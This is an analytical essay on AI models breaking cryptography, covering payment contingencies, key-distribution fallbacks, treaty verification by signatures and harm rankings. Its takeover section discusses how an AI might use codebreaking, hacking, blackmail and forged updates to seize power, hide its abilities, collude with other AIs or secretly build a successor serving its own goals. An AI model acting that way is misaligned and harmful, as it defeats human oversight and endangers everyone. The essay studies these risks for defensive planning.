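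Payment operators could prepare for this situation. Eurasia Review recommends that they rehearse the withdrawal of one authentication method on an isolated network and measure how many payments they can still verify and complete on time. They should also agree which payments get priority when capacity is short, since the largest are not always the most urgent. A separately authenticated channel would let them tell each other which instructions they had held, rejected or settled. These measures are much cheaper than replacing all their cryptography in an emergency, and they would also be useful in other outages.

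### Depending on intermediaries

In these scenarios, people can eventually switch to another public-key scheme. In September 2026, AI Frontiers considered what would happen if AI showed that every such scheme was breakable. People would then live in what Impagliazzo called Minicrypt, a world where strangers cannot agree on a secret over the internet.

Friends could still meet and scan a code from each other's phones. A source who wanted to contact a journalist without meeting would have a harder time, and nobody could meet the operator of every website. AI Frontiers predicts that people would rely on an intermediary instead. The intermediary would give each user a secret key on a physical object like a SIM card. When the user visited a website, the intermediary would send the same new key to the user and the site.

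The intermediary could then read everything and impersonate its users. A government could order it to hand over keys, check users' ages or identities, or cut somebody off. The US government sought a similar power in the 1990s with the Clipper chip, an encryption chip for telephones whose keys the government would have held. Few people adopted it, and they had public-key encryption as an alternative, which would not exist in Minicrypt.

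To reduce this danger, AI Frontiers proposes splitting the job among several providers, as Schneier also suggested, but placing them in different countries. With five providers, for example, any three might be needed to produce a key. A method called secret sharing makes this possible without public-key cryptography. Suppose that the secret is 7. The user picks a random curve that starts at 7, such as y = 7 + 2x + 3x², and gives each provider one point on it: (1, 12), (2, 23), (3, 40), (4, 63) or (5, 92). Any three points determine the curve and therefore the secret. Two points fit some curve for every possible starting value. (Real systems keep only remainders after division by a prime, so that two points reveal nothing at all.)

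Someone who hacked one provider could not read the user's messages, and neither could a government with power over only one or two of the five. AI Frontiers recommends that engineers standardize such a system and build it into browsers now, because a rushed version would probably protect privacy less well. It acknowledges that the system would still be weaker than today's end-to-end encryption, which does not require users to trust any provider.

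The first objection to this argument is that losing all public-key encryption is much less likely than losing RSA and elliptic curves. Anthropic's lattice papers raised the company's confidence in unstructured lattices, according to The Block. AI Frontiers replies that frequent breaks could have the same effect as a total loss, since NIST says new algorithms have historically taken 10 to 20 years to come into use. This is a reasonable concern for power plants and payment terminals, but browsers have adopted post-quantum encryption much faster.

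Strangers could still communicate with some secrecy in Minicrypt. In the 1970s Ralph Merkle described a way for two people to agree on a key using puzzles that take some effort to solve. If each of them does a million steps of work, an eavesdropper needs about a trillion to find the key. That gap is too small to protect a bank, though it might be enough for a message that needs to stay secret for only an hour.

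The proposed remedy also has a political weakness. Three allied governments could each compel the provider in their own country, and an authoritarian government could block foreign providers and require its citizens to use domestic ones. Building the system early might even cause the surveillance it is meant to limit, if governments made people use it while ordinary public-key encryption still worked. It seems sensible to design and test the protocol now but keep it out of everyday use unless public-key encryption fails.

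## Cryptographic failure in AI takeover scenarios

An AI system might also break cryptography as one step in a takeover. Accounts of AI takeover often involve hacking, meaning getting into computers without permission by any route, such as a software flaw, a stolen password or a dishonest employee. Breaking the mathematics of a cryptographic algorithm is a much narrower task, and an AI could be very good at hacking but still unable to factor a 2,048-bit number.

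### What four takeover accounts describe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is the oldest of the four accounts considered here. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, summarizes its argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022). Bostrom imagines an AI with "cognitive superpowers", which include hacking into software around the world, manipulating people, making money and inventing weapons. He does not list codebreaking separately. He does use cryptography in one idea for controlling an AI, which is to make it want "cryptographic reward tokens", secret numbers that people would give it in return for good behavior. The idea would fail if the AI could work out the numbers itself.

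Karnofsky argues that AIs with roughly human abilities could defeat humanity through numbers alone. Whoever trained the first such system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year. Without needing a new attack on a cipher, the copies could recruit human allies, earn money, buy servers, build weapons, and look for the security holes that he believes are widespread in company servers.

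*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) gives encryption a slightly larger role. Chinese spies steal the weights of an American AI, the numbers that make up the trained model. They use an insider's access and a side channel to copy the encryption keys, which lets them decrypt the stolen files in China without breaking the cipher. In the scenario's "race" ending, the AI gains power mainly by giving politicians and generals excellent advice. It then runs a huge robot economy and kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the story would still make sense if the AI were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist.

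Sable is a fictional AI in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes a passage in which Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis but does not, because a proof would attract too much attention. In another passage, copies of Sable break into its maker's computers and replace the weights of a smaller model. Neither passage involves a broken cipher, but an AI with that much mathematical ability might well find better attacks on ciphers, and it would have the same reason to hide them.

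All four accounts appeared before AI models began to find serious attacks on cryptography in 2026, so their lack of codebreaking is only weak evidence that codebreaking wouldn't matter. Still, people who have thought hard about takeover have described several routes that don't need it.

### Four premises

One can still argue that a cryptographic break could decide a takeover. The argument has four premises:

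1. An AI finds a practical break before anybody else knows about it.
2. The break opens systems that the AI could not enter by cheaper methods.
3. Access to those systems gives the AI lasting power over money, machines or people.
4. Defenders cannot recover in time.

The argument depends on all four premises. If each had an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be about 41 percent. At 50 percent each, it would be about 6 percent. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but a person who finds every premise fairly plausible should still doubt the conclusion.

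### Finding a break first

The best reason to expect an AI to find a break first is how much work it could do. AI Frontiers notes that the main archive for cryptography papers received around 2,300 submissions in 2025, which suggests a few thousand active researchers. Perhaps a few hundred work on any one branch of post-quantum cryptography. If Karnofsky's AI population numbered 300 million and one copy in a thousand worked on cryptanalysis, 300,000 copies would be working on it. Developers can also train models for this work fairly easily, because a program can check whether an attack recovered the key.

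A cryptographic break could come suddenly. An interview with Vitalik Buterin for 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, opens with a worst case in which someone uses a single advance, such as an algorithmic improvement, to take over before anyone catches up. The passage discusses technology in general, but a fast factoring method would be that kind of advance.

The events of 2026 give some reason to doubt these scenarios. OpenAI and Anthropic separately found undisclosed weaknesses in cryptographic systems, so an AI could not count on being the only one to know of a weakness. The discovery would also have to be practical to use, and Anthropic's lattice attack was not. An attack that needs a vast computation would require hardware that someone owns and electricity that someone pays for.

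These objections are good when people watch the AI closely, but weaker when it does most of a company's research. In the *AI 2027* scenario, it does, and the human staff can barely follow the work by September 2027.

### Entering systems that nothing else opens

An attacker can compromise most targets without breaking their cryptography. In *The Intersection of Encryption and AI*, Schneier (2026) says he has argued since 2000 that cryptography is poorly suited to solving the main problems of network security, such as credit-card theft, identity theft, viruses and network penetration.

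Some of the best-protected targets would also survive a break in public-key cryptography. An army's central command can deliver symmetric keys by hand, so its units don't have to agree on keys with strangers over an open network.

The premise is most plausible for well-defended organizations that constantly deal with strangers, such as cloud providers and operating system makers. They patch their software quickly, monitor their networks and guard their private keys, but none of this would stop an attacker who could forge their update signatures.

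### Turning access into power

Money would be the easiest gain. Stolen cryptocurrency could pay for servers and for the human allies in Karnofsky's scenario. Decrypted messages could provide material for blackmail, which the AI in *AI 2027* might use against an uncooperative official. Forged updates could give an AI control of machines.

Yet control of a computer does not automatically give control of anything outside it. Owners can cut the power to a hijacked factory, and employees can ignore orders once they know the orders are forged. The AI in *AI 2027* holds back from an open coup in late 2027 because people could probably still "pull the plug". The researcher Tom Davidson, commenting on Kokotajlo's *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), expects that building enough physical infrastructure for a takeover would take years.

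This objection will be weaker if robots do most physical work. In *AI 2027*, factories make a million robots a month by the end of 2028. If all those robots accepted updates signed with one vulnerable key, an attacker who forged a signature could command them without building any.

A fast factoring method would help an AI only with codebreaking, while a fast method for every problem in NP would also help it design computer chips and find mathematical proofs. Those abilities could be more useful to it than anything it decrypted.

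### Preventing recovery

If an AI could forge digital signatures, defenders would have trouble distributing software fixes that computers could verify as genuine. The AI might also act within hours, while replacing a cryptographic algorithm everywhere takes years.

Defenders would need enough trustworthy communication to find the attacker's computers and shut them down, but they would not have to restore the whole internet. Symmetric ciphers and hash functions would probably still work, couriers could carry keys, and officials could meet in person. Relying on these methods would badly disrupt commerce, but they might be enough for a government and its electricity companies to coordinate the shutdown.

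An AI that broke encryption only to read messages could keep this secret for years, but it would gain information rather than direct control. If it emptied accounts or forged software updates, people could see the results and start disconnecting systems. The AI would then have to secure lasting power before they finished. Breaking cryptography therefore seems more likely to help a takeover that is already well advanced than to start one.

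### Testing the argument against three kinds of defense

Suppose first that an AI can already exploit most software. Central Banking's *Myths and realities of AI hacking* reports Anthropic's claim that Mythos was the first general-purpose model to find and exploit software vulnerabilities by itself at a human level. An AI far better than that could copy keys and passwords from the computers that use them, so it would rarely need to calculate a key. If software flaws let it into 95 of every 100 servers, a cryptographic break could open at most five more. The break would also let it read traffic recorded years ago and return to some systems after their owners had fixed the flaws. These gains would be useful but would seldom decide the outcome of a takeover attempt.

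Against a hardened, "air-gapped" system, one without outside connections, a factoring method would help an AI only if somebody carried in a file or device and relied on a forged signature to judge it genuine. In *AI 2027*, China puts much of its AI computing in an air-gapped site, and American cyberattacks do no serious immediate damage. In the scenario's notes, Kokotajlo and Lifland identify the site's chip supply, its few human workers and its power supply as the most promising targets.

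If a system stays connected to a network but its owner has removed nearly every software flaw, attacking the mathematics behind its cryptography may become the easiest way in. Better software therefore makes a cryptographic break more valuable to an attacker. The four premises fit this situation best, although an owner that careful would probably have replaced RSA early.

The last possibility is that several strong AIs exist and some of them defend people. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* begins with a four-way race in 2027 that includes three leading companies in the United States. A defending AI might find the same break as the attacker and warn everyone. If three defenders each had an independent 50 percent chance of finding it within three months, the chance that none did would be 12.5 percent.

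Their chances would not really be independent. The researcher Abram Demski, commenting on Kokotajlo's post, expects that even hundreds of AI companies would train their models with similar methods and data. This similarity might make a defending AI more likely to find the attacker's method, but it would also make the AIs more likely to share bad goals. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, thinks that several such AIs would probably cooperate against humanity and divide the gains. The American and Chinese AIs in *AI 2027* do this.

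The commenter GideonF replies that one AI might do better by helping humans defeat the other AIs in exchange for, say, 80 percent of all future resources. Thane Ruthenis objects that people could not enforce such a deal or verify that the AI meant to keep it. Ruthenis is probably right about a deal that broad, but a warning about cryptography is unusually easy to check. If the AI factors a new RSA key, people know that keys of that size are unsafe, even if they don't trust the AI.

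### Cryptography as a defense for weaker parties

In his essay "My techno-optimism", covered by Fortune (2023), Buterin argues that people can develop technologies that protect weaker parties well enough to make a takeover much harder. The essay proposes "defensive acceleration", which means speeding up technologies that make the world safer while restricting or slowing those that concentrate power or create uncontrolled risks. BeInCrypto lists encryption and blockchains among Buterin's examples. According to Bitcoinist, in January 2025 Buterin named hacking, an engineered plague and the spread of distrust as ways an AI takeover could happen.

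Encryption seems ideal for this purpose because a weak defender can easily offset an attacker's enormous advantage in computing power, whereas a small country cannot easily offset a far larger army. If the attacker has a billion times more computers, the defender can cancel that advantage by adding 30 bits to a symmetric key, which even a cheap phone can do.

This works only if the attacker has no shortcut. Pebblebed's proposal to build barriers around AI out of hard problems depends on the same unproven assumption.

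*My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025) predicts that cybersecurity will eventually favor defenders strongly. For a while, an attacker with exclusive access to a superintelligent bug-finder would find many flaws. But once such tools are widely available, developers can use them to find flaws before releasing their code. Buterin expects bugs to persist in unimportant programs and in cases where people struggle to specify what they want, but not in the systems that keep people alive. He also wants hardware that people can inspect to confirm it matches the maker's description.

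Buterin supports this with a chart of falling bug rates based on an AI-generated survey, which is weak evidence. The underlying argument, that a developer can find and remove bugs before any attacker sees the code, is better.

Buterin never mentions encryption in his reply, which leaves a gap. Formal verification can prove that an update program does what its specification requires. But if the specification is to install any file with a valid RSA signature, and somebody can forge RSA signatures, the verified program will install the forgery. Buterin has since called for backup foundations for some lattice-based cryptography, so he does not take its security for granted.

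Kokotajlo's main objection is that nobody has a loyal AI in the race ending, so people would have to get their defensive tools from the same AIs that threaten them. He fears that even a trustworthy AI would lose if it were six months behind. He would be more optimistic if several companies stayed within three months of the leader and at least one had a trustworthy AI. Davidson thinks a six-month gap would be acceptable because a physical takeover would take so long.

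For cryptography, preparation matters more than the exact length of an attacker's lead. An attacker with a six-month lead has plenty of time to exploit a bank that needs four years to replace RSA, but would gain little against one that already uses symmetric keys and hash-based signatures. Unlike many of the other defenses Buterin wants, these already exist, and people designed and studied them before AI could do the work, so nobody has to trust a future AI to supply them.

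Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that securing the internet would stop a superintelligence. In "If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?", an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superintelligence would find another route, such as starting a religion or buying robots and building a secret laboratory. If they are right, neither sound cryptography nor a cryptographic break would decide the outcome of a conflict with a superintelligence. Their argument is weaker for the roughly human-level AIs that Karnofsky describes, because closing off the easy routes could slow those AIs down and leave them with fewer allies.

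### Why agreements on AI may depend on signatures

Buterin supports a treaty on the most advanced AI hardware and notes that many technologies for securing hardware would also help verify compliance. Any such treaty requires each government to trust reports from equipment on another government's territory, which is an old problem.

During the Cold War, Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories worked on this problem for seismic sensors that would detect secret nuclear tests. The country that hosted a sensor wanted to read its data to make sure it transmitted only ground movements. The other country wanted to know that the host had not altered the data. Digital signatures can satisfy both, because the host can read and check every message but cannot forge one.

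An agreement to limit AI could use signatures in several ways:

- A chip could sign a record of the computing it has done, which inspectors could compare with what its owner declared.
- The chip could reject any firmware without an agreed authority's signature, so that its owner could not remove the limits.
- Officials could sign permissions to run a system and orders to stop it.

If someone can forge these signatures, inspectors cannot tell true records from false ones, and machines cannot distinguish real orders from fake ones. The forger might be a government that wants to cheat, or the AI whose activities the agreement limits, which could be a better cryptanalyst than anyone checking it.

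In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin suggests that industrial AI chips could stop working unless they received signatures from three international bodies every week. The same signatures would work on every chip, so the three bodies could not quietly exempt one country. But if all three used the same vulnerable algorithm, anyone who discovered how to break it could forge the signatures and keep every chip running. It would be much safer for each body to use a different type of algorithm, with at least one based only on hash functions.

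A signature shows which key signed a message, but not whether the message is true. A damaged or altered sensor can sign a false measurement with its genuine key. Inspectors would therefore still need to visit data centers, examine chips and measure electricity use.

In *AI 2027*, the United States and China agree to replace their AIs with one that both countries' AIs design together, and America replaces its chips under international monitoring. The deal fails because the old AIs secretly build the new one to serve their own goals. Even perfect cryptographic signatures could not have exposed this, because they would prove only that the chips were running the agreed model.

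People could at least choose the signature algorithms and generate the keys before they build the AI that the agreement is meant to constrain. Ruthenis warns that a superintelligence could exploit bugs in the programs that check its proofs. The program that checks a hash-based signature is comparatively short, so several independent teams could write and examine their own versions in advance. People have to choose the algorithm before the chips leave the factory, because a chip with a permanent RSA key cannot switch to a safer algorithm later.

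## How cryptographic harm ranks against physical, economic and informational harm

A takeover would be the worst consequence of a cryptographic failure, but most of the possible consequences are smaller and easier to compare with other kinds of harm. It helps to sort harm into three classes:

- Physical harm is death, injury, or damage to things people depend on. Pandemics, bombings and wrecked power stations are examples.
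- Economic harm is lost wealth or income, such as a fall in output or a payment system that stops working.
- Informational harm is damage to what people can know, prove or keep private. Manipulation, surveillance and the loss of trustworthy land records all belong here.

One event can lead to several kinds of harm. In 1994 the Rwandan radio station RTLM urged its Hutu listeners to kill Tutsi. David Yanagizawa-Drott's *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014) estimates that the broadcasts caused about 10 percent of participation in the violence. The propaganda was an informational harm that led to physical harm, including deaths.

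### Why cryptographic failure is not a fourth class

Cryptographic failure usually does harm indirectly, by making other attacks possible. Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010, included low-level software signed with keys that its makers had stolen from two Taiwanese companies, so Windows accepted it as genuine. The program then did physical damage, making centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant spin at damaging speeds and destroying about 1,000 of them.

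Treating cryptographic failure as a separate class of harm can lead to counting the same harm twice. If a forged software update blacks out a city and costs its businesses $5 billion, a risk assessment with separate chapters on economic and cryptographic harm might include the $5 billion in both and report a total of $10 billion. Listing causes and harms separately, and adding up only the harms, is safer.

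A loss can also be counted twice when it has two causes. If the blackout needed both a forged signature and access to the power company's network, preventing either one would have saved the full $5 billion. Each defense could be worth that much by itself, but buying both would still save only $5 billion.

Two harms that seem to come from cryptographic failure alone, lost privacy and the cost of replacing algorithms, fit the informational and economic classes and don't require a fourth. If a stranger decrypts someone's medical records, that person has lost privacy even if the stranger does nothing with them. Replacing algorithms costs money whether or not anybody attacks. In 2024 the White House estimated that moving the US government's priority systems to post-quantum cryptography would cost about $7.1 billion over ten years, excluding national security systems.

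### Where current risk documents put it

The most widely endorsed summary of AI risk is the International AI Safety Report, which a panel chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published in February 2026. It synthesizes research and makes no specific policy recommendations. It groups risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026*.

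The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more binding in practice. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, EU regulators will assume that a company following the code complies with the matching parts of the AI Act. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin lists the four risks named in the final code as weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and manipulation.

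AI companies also publish their own rules. The table compares these documents, including Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and two from OpenAI. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements, while its *Preparedness Framework* sets out the company's own approach.

| Document | Main risks named | Where cryptanalysis fits |
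|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Malicious use, including cyberattacks and biological weapons; malfunctions, including loss of control; systemic risks, including effects on jobs | Nearest to cyberattacks |
| EU code of practice | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; manipulation | Cyberattacks |
| OpenAI, governance framework | The same four as the EU code | Cyberattacks; none of three tiers mentions it |
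| OpenAI, preparedness framework | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Cybersecurity |
| Anthropic | Known and new chemical or biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | No cyber threshold |
| Google | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; AI research and misalignment | Cyberattacks; one level |

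None of them gives cryptanalysis its own threshold. The EU code allows for one, because it also requires companies to look for risks beyond the four. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) says that this wider search covers risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, with threats to critical sectors as one example. A developer could reasonably list a break of RSA among these risks.

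Such documents also go out of date quickly. TechInformed quotes the February report as finding that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" without people. In September, OpenAI rated its Astra model Critical for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the rating means that with the right tools the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already begun rewriting its preparedness framework in August.

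### Do cyber thresholds fit a mathematical attack?

OpenAI's governance framework bases its tiers on hacking ability. A model reaches the top tier if it can develop working attacks on unknown flaws in many hardened systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of cyberattack from start to finish. A model that discovered a fast way to factor large numbers but was poor at breaking into networks might not reach that tier, even though publishing its method could do more damage than many intrusions.

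That gap may matter little in practice, because a model with such mathematical ability would probably also be excellent at hacking and trigger the same safeguards. It matters more for testing, because a company that measures only hacking may not look for a cryptographic attack until a researcher happens to find one.

OpenAI's preparedness framework has a more useful test for deciding which risks to track. As OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes it, a risk should be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. A cryptographic break meets most of these criteria fairly well:

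- It is plausible, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both found real weaknesses.
- It is easy to measure, as CryptanalysisBench shows.
- Some of the harm is irremediable, because nobody can make a decrypted message secret again.
- It is new to the extent that the attacker could not have done the same damage by older methods.

Severity is the difficult criterion, partly because OpenAI uses two definitions. Under the governance framework, an incident is severe if it causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. The preparedness framework requires thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. A forged update that cost companies $10 billion would be ten times the lower financial threshold but far below the higher one.

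Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold. It concerns risks such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and a sudden loss of trust in online signatures might count as such destabilization. Its threshold for automated research also covers fields where rapid progress could threaten international security. Cryptanalysis would fit that description, but Anthropic's examples are energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself, and for now the company tests only AI research. The policy covers only part of Anthropic's safety work, so the omission is not evidence that the company ignores hacking.

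Google recommends only moderately strong protection for a model that reaches its cyber threshold. It argues that automated defenses and changes in people's behavior would limit the harm if someone stole the model. This argument is good when applied to software flaws, which developers can often patch in days, but much weaker for a mathematical flaw in RSA, which no patch can fix. Google argues for protecting models that could help with chemical or biological weapons partly because defenses are hard to build, and the same reason applies to a model that could find a flaw in RSA.

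Google DeepMind (2025) says the framework should address risks in proportion to their severity. In April 2026 the company added lower "tracked" levels for some risks, including weapons, but not for cyberattacks. A tracked level for cryptanalysis would make sense. For example, it could apply when a model substantially reduces the resources needed to attack a widely used algorithm, even if the attack is still impractical.

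OpenAI and Anthropic treat cryptanalysis as a special case in practice. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks* reports that both are adding safeguards to stop their public and internal models from helping attack the cryptography that protects the internet. They are also restricting access to their cryptographic research and tightening security around their most advanced models. They took these steps after finding the weaknesses. If they had set a threshold in advance, outsiders would have known what to expect.

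### RAND's study of extinction

Human extinction is the most extreme physical harm. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND examined whether an AI could cause it through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate changes to the climate, and what the AI would have to do. They chose these three threats because each might conceivably kill everyone.

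The researchers found that human extinction would be very hard to cause in every case, but they could not rule it out. Even a large nuclear war would probably leave survivors. A disease would have to reach isolated communities, or something else would have to kill the people it missed. An AI could in theory produce enough powerful greenhouse gases to make the planet uninhabitable, but this would require industry on a scale people would probably notice.

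According to the study, an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the goal of doing so, control over the physical systems involved, the ability to keep running without human maintenance, and the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough. Codebreaking is not one of the four, but it could help with the second, for example by letting an AI send forged commands to a factory, and perhaps with the fourth. It would not help with the third, because machines would still need maintenance after their human operators had died.

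This is good evidence that a cryptographic break would not lead directly to extinction. It is weaker evidence about smaller disasters, because the study was deliberately limited to extinction.

### What experts and the public worry about

Surveys give another way to rank AI harms, though the answers depend heavily on which harms the pollsters list. The Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares 5,410 American adults with 1,013 AI experts, all questioned in 2024. It gives the share of each group that was "extremely" or "very" concerned about several effects of AI:

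| Possible effect | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| People getting inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |
| Job losses | 56% | 25% |
| Bias in AI decisions | 55% | 55% |

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,446 American adults in August 2025, 77 percent worried that people could use AI to stir up political chaos, and 71 percent worried that AI would put too many people out of work permanently.

An older survey by the research group AI Impacts is more useful for comparing informational with physical harm. In late 2023 the group asked 2,778 AI researchers how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. Of the respondents, 86 percent said the spread of false information, for instance through deepfakes, deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern, and 73 percent said the same about dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses.

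"Concern" mixes how bad an event would be with how likely it is, and deepfakes were already common, so these results don't show that the researchers think deepfakes are worse than a pandemic. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* partly avoids this problem by asking more than 1,300 experts to rate the likely severity of global risks of all kinds, not only those from AI. Misinformation ranked second and cyber insecurity sixth over the next two years, and the harmful effects of AI ranked fifth over ten years.

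None of these surveys included a question specifically about AI breaking encryption, and all predate the warnings of December 2026. They show that informational harm worries both groups, but provide almost no evidence about where people would rank a cryptographic failure.

### Comparing the classes

Whole classes of harm are difficult to compare because physical harm alone ranges from a broken arm to extinction. The table therefore compares a practical break of RSA and elliptic curves with one serious example from each of the other classes. Entries marked E rest mainly on evidence, such as past events, and those marked J rest mainly on judgment.

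| | Engineered pandemic (physical) | Long payment failure (economic) | Mass manipulation or surveillance (informational) | Practical break of RSA and elliptic curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst plausible severity | Tens of millions of deaths or more (J) | A depression (J) | Lasting loss of political freedom (J) | Serious harm in all three classes (J) |
| Likelihood in ten years | Low (J) | Low (J) | Already happening in some countries (E); rare at its worst (J) | Unknown, but no longer remote (J) |
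| Speed | Weeks to months (E) | Hours to days (E) | Months to years (E) | Hours for forgery (J); reading can continue unnoticed for years (E) |
| Warning | Early cases may give some (E) | Often none (E) | Usually gradual (J) | Possibly none (J) |
| Reversibility | Deaths are permanent (E) | Output usually recovers (E) | Slow and uncertain (J) | Algorithms are replaceable, but exposed secrets are not (E) |
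| Other capabilities needed | Laboratory skills, materials and a way to spread the disease (E) | Access to the payment system (E) | A large audience, or officials to act on what they learn (E) | Recorded traffic, network access or a way to spend stolen money (E) |

The top two rows matter most and have the weakest support. Past pandemics at least show how large the harm can be. The 1918 influenza killed roughly 50 million people by a common estimate, and the World Health Organization attributed 14.9 million excess deaths to the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020 and 2021. The first pandemic had a natural origin, and the second probably did too, so we can't use either to estimate how likely an AI-assisted attack is.

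In the Great Depression, US output fell by more than a quarter between 1929 and 1933 and didn't recover until about 1936. No payment failure has caused a loss close to that size. Loss estimates for a quantum attack on banks assume a panic and a recession as well as the attack.

The best evidence on cryptographic breaks concerns their speed and reversibility, and comes from cases such as Enigma and ROCA. The likelihood entry is a judgment because OpenAI and Anthropic have not said how practical their findings are, and it could change quickly if they did.

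### Marginal harm

An attacker who uses a cryptographic break might have done much of the same damage without it, so the marginal harm of the break is only the damage the attacker would not otherwise have done.

Suppose a gang steals $200 million a year with fake emails and software flaws. It then learns to forge RSA signatures, finds this easier, and steals $250 million the next year entirely by forgery. The forged signatures cost victims $250 million, but the marginal harm of forgery is $50 million, because without it the gang would have stolen the other $200 million by its old methods.

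The NotPetya attack of 2017 did $10 billion in damage, by a White House estimate, without breaking any cipher. Russian military hackers broke into the company behind a popular Ukrainian accounting program and used its update system to send out destructive software, which spread to companies around the world. The ability to forge signatures would have added little to that attack, though it might have let the same hackers target a company whose network they could not enter.

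The marginal harm of breaking encryption is larger for recorded messages. An intelligence service might have recorded a million encrypted messages from a foreign ministry and already obtained the text of 50,000 through spies and hacked phones. If it breaks the encryption, it can read the other 950,000. Hacking the ministry now would not recover messages that senders and recipients have deleted along with the keys. This is a reason to worry more about lost secrets than about theft or sabotage, for which attackers have plenty of other methods.

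The answer also depends on the baseline, and AI companies use different ones. Google compares the harm from its models with a world without generative AI. OpenAI's tier for helping novices make known biological or chemical weapons uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline. Anthropic's "marginal risk analysis" compares the risk from its own systems with the risk that other companies' systems already pose.

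Anthropic's comparison with competitors can mislead when several companies have the same capability. If two companies each have a model that can find an attack on RSA, each can correctly say that holding back its own model would prevent nothing, yet criminals would still get the attack. The companies' separate discoveries in 2026 make this a practical concern. Anthropic's policy partly addresses it. The company must acknowledge when a model poses a high risk in absolute terms, and its board and an independent trust must approve any decision that relies heavily on this comparison.

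### Worst case and expected loss

Even people who agree on all the facts can rank harms differently. One way is to compare the worst that could happen. Another is to multiply each loss by its probability, which gives the expected loss. The figures below are invented and cover ten years:

| Event | Probability | Loss if it happens | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | 0.1% | $50 trillion | $50 billion |
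| Practical cryptographic break | 10% | $1 trillion | $100 billion |
| Online fraud and manipulation | 100% | $300 billion | $300 billion |

Ranked by worst case, the pandemic comes first, the cryptographic break second and fraud third. Ranking them by expected loss reverses the order, which leaves the cryptographic break in the middle.

The ranking is sensitive to its assumptions. If attackers would have caused 60 percent of the cryptographic loss by other means, the expected marginal loss is $40 billion, which is below the pandemic's expected loss. If the pandemic's probability is 1 percent instead of 0.1 percent, its expected loss rises to $500 billion, the largest of the three. Nobody can estimate such probabilities to within a factor of ten, so a ranking by expected loss is less precise than it looks.

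Expected loss also treats ten losses of $1 trillion as equal to one loss of $10 trillion. That is questionable because a country can recover between smaller disasters, while one much larger disaster might destroy the institutions it needs to recover. People who care most about lasting damage therefore have good reason to give the worst cases extra weight. Doing so raises pandemics and nuclear war in the ranking relative to cryptographic failure, unless the failure contributes to a takeover.

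### The case for a higher ranking

The best argument for ranking cryptographic failure higher is that many systems depend on the same few algorithms. The US agencies' December statement concerned technology, communications, energy, healthcare and finance, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. The agencies also expect advanced AI capabilities to spread to cybercriminals and US adversaries.

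When many institutions depend on the same cryptography, they can all fail at once. Suppose that each of 1,000 hospitals has a separate 1 percent chance of losing its computers in a given year. About ten will lose them, and neighboring hospitals can take their patients. If all 1,000 instead rely on one signature algorithm, and there is a 1 percent chance each year that somebody breaks it and disables every hospital's computers, the average is still ten hospitals a year. But the losses all come in about one year out of 100, when no hospital can take patients from the others.

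Real hospitals would not all fail together, because an attacker would still have to reach each network. But the example shows that the average number of victims can hide the main danger.

The other strong argument is that a break in key agreement also exposes traffic recorded in the past. Anthropic says the weaknesses it and OpenAI found have always existed, so somebody else could have found one earlier and secretly used it to decrypt recordings. There is no public evidence that this happened, but nobody can rule it out by checking when the weakness was introduced, as a software company can with a bug.

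### The case for a lower ranking

Breaking a cipher could kill people only indirectly, for example if a hospital lost access to its records. Past cyberattacks on hospitals give some idea of the scale. The 2017 WannaCry attack disrupted many British hospitals, but Saira Ghafur and colleagues (2019) found no increase in deaths there. Hannah Neprash and colleagues at the University of Minnesota estimated in 2023 that ransomware attacks on American hospitals had killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. A severe pandemic kills more people than that in an hour.

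These attacks were local, so they may understate the harm a nationwide failure would do. Even so, a cryptographic break could approach COVID-19's death toll only if it caused hospital failures on a vastly larger scale or helped somebody use a weapon.

People can also replace algorithms, and the weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic found do not affect the post-quantum standards. An organization that cannot switch in time can disconnect its most important computers, at considerable cost. By contrast, people facing a new airborne disease cannot stop breathing while scientists develop a vaccine.

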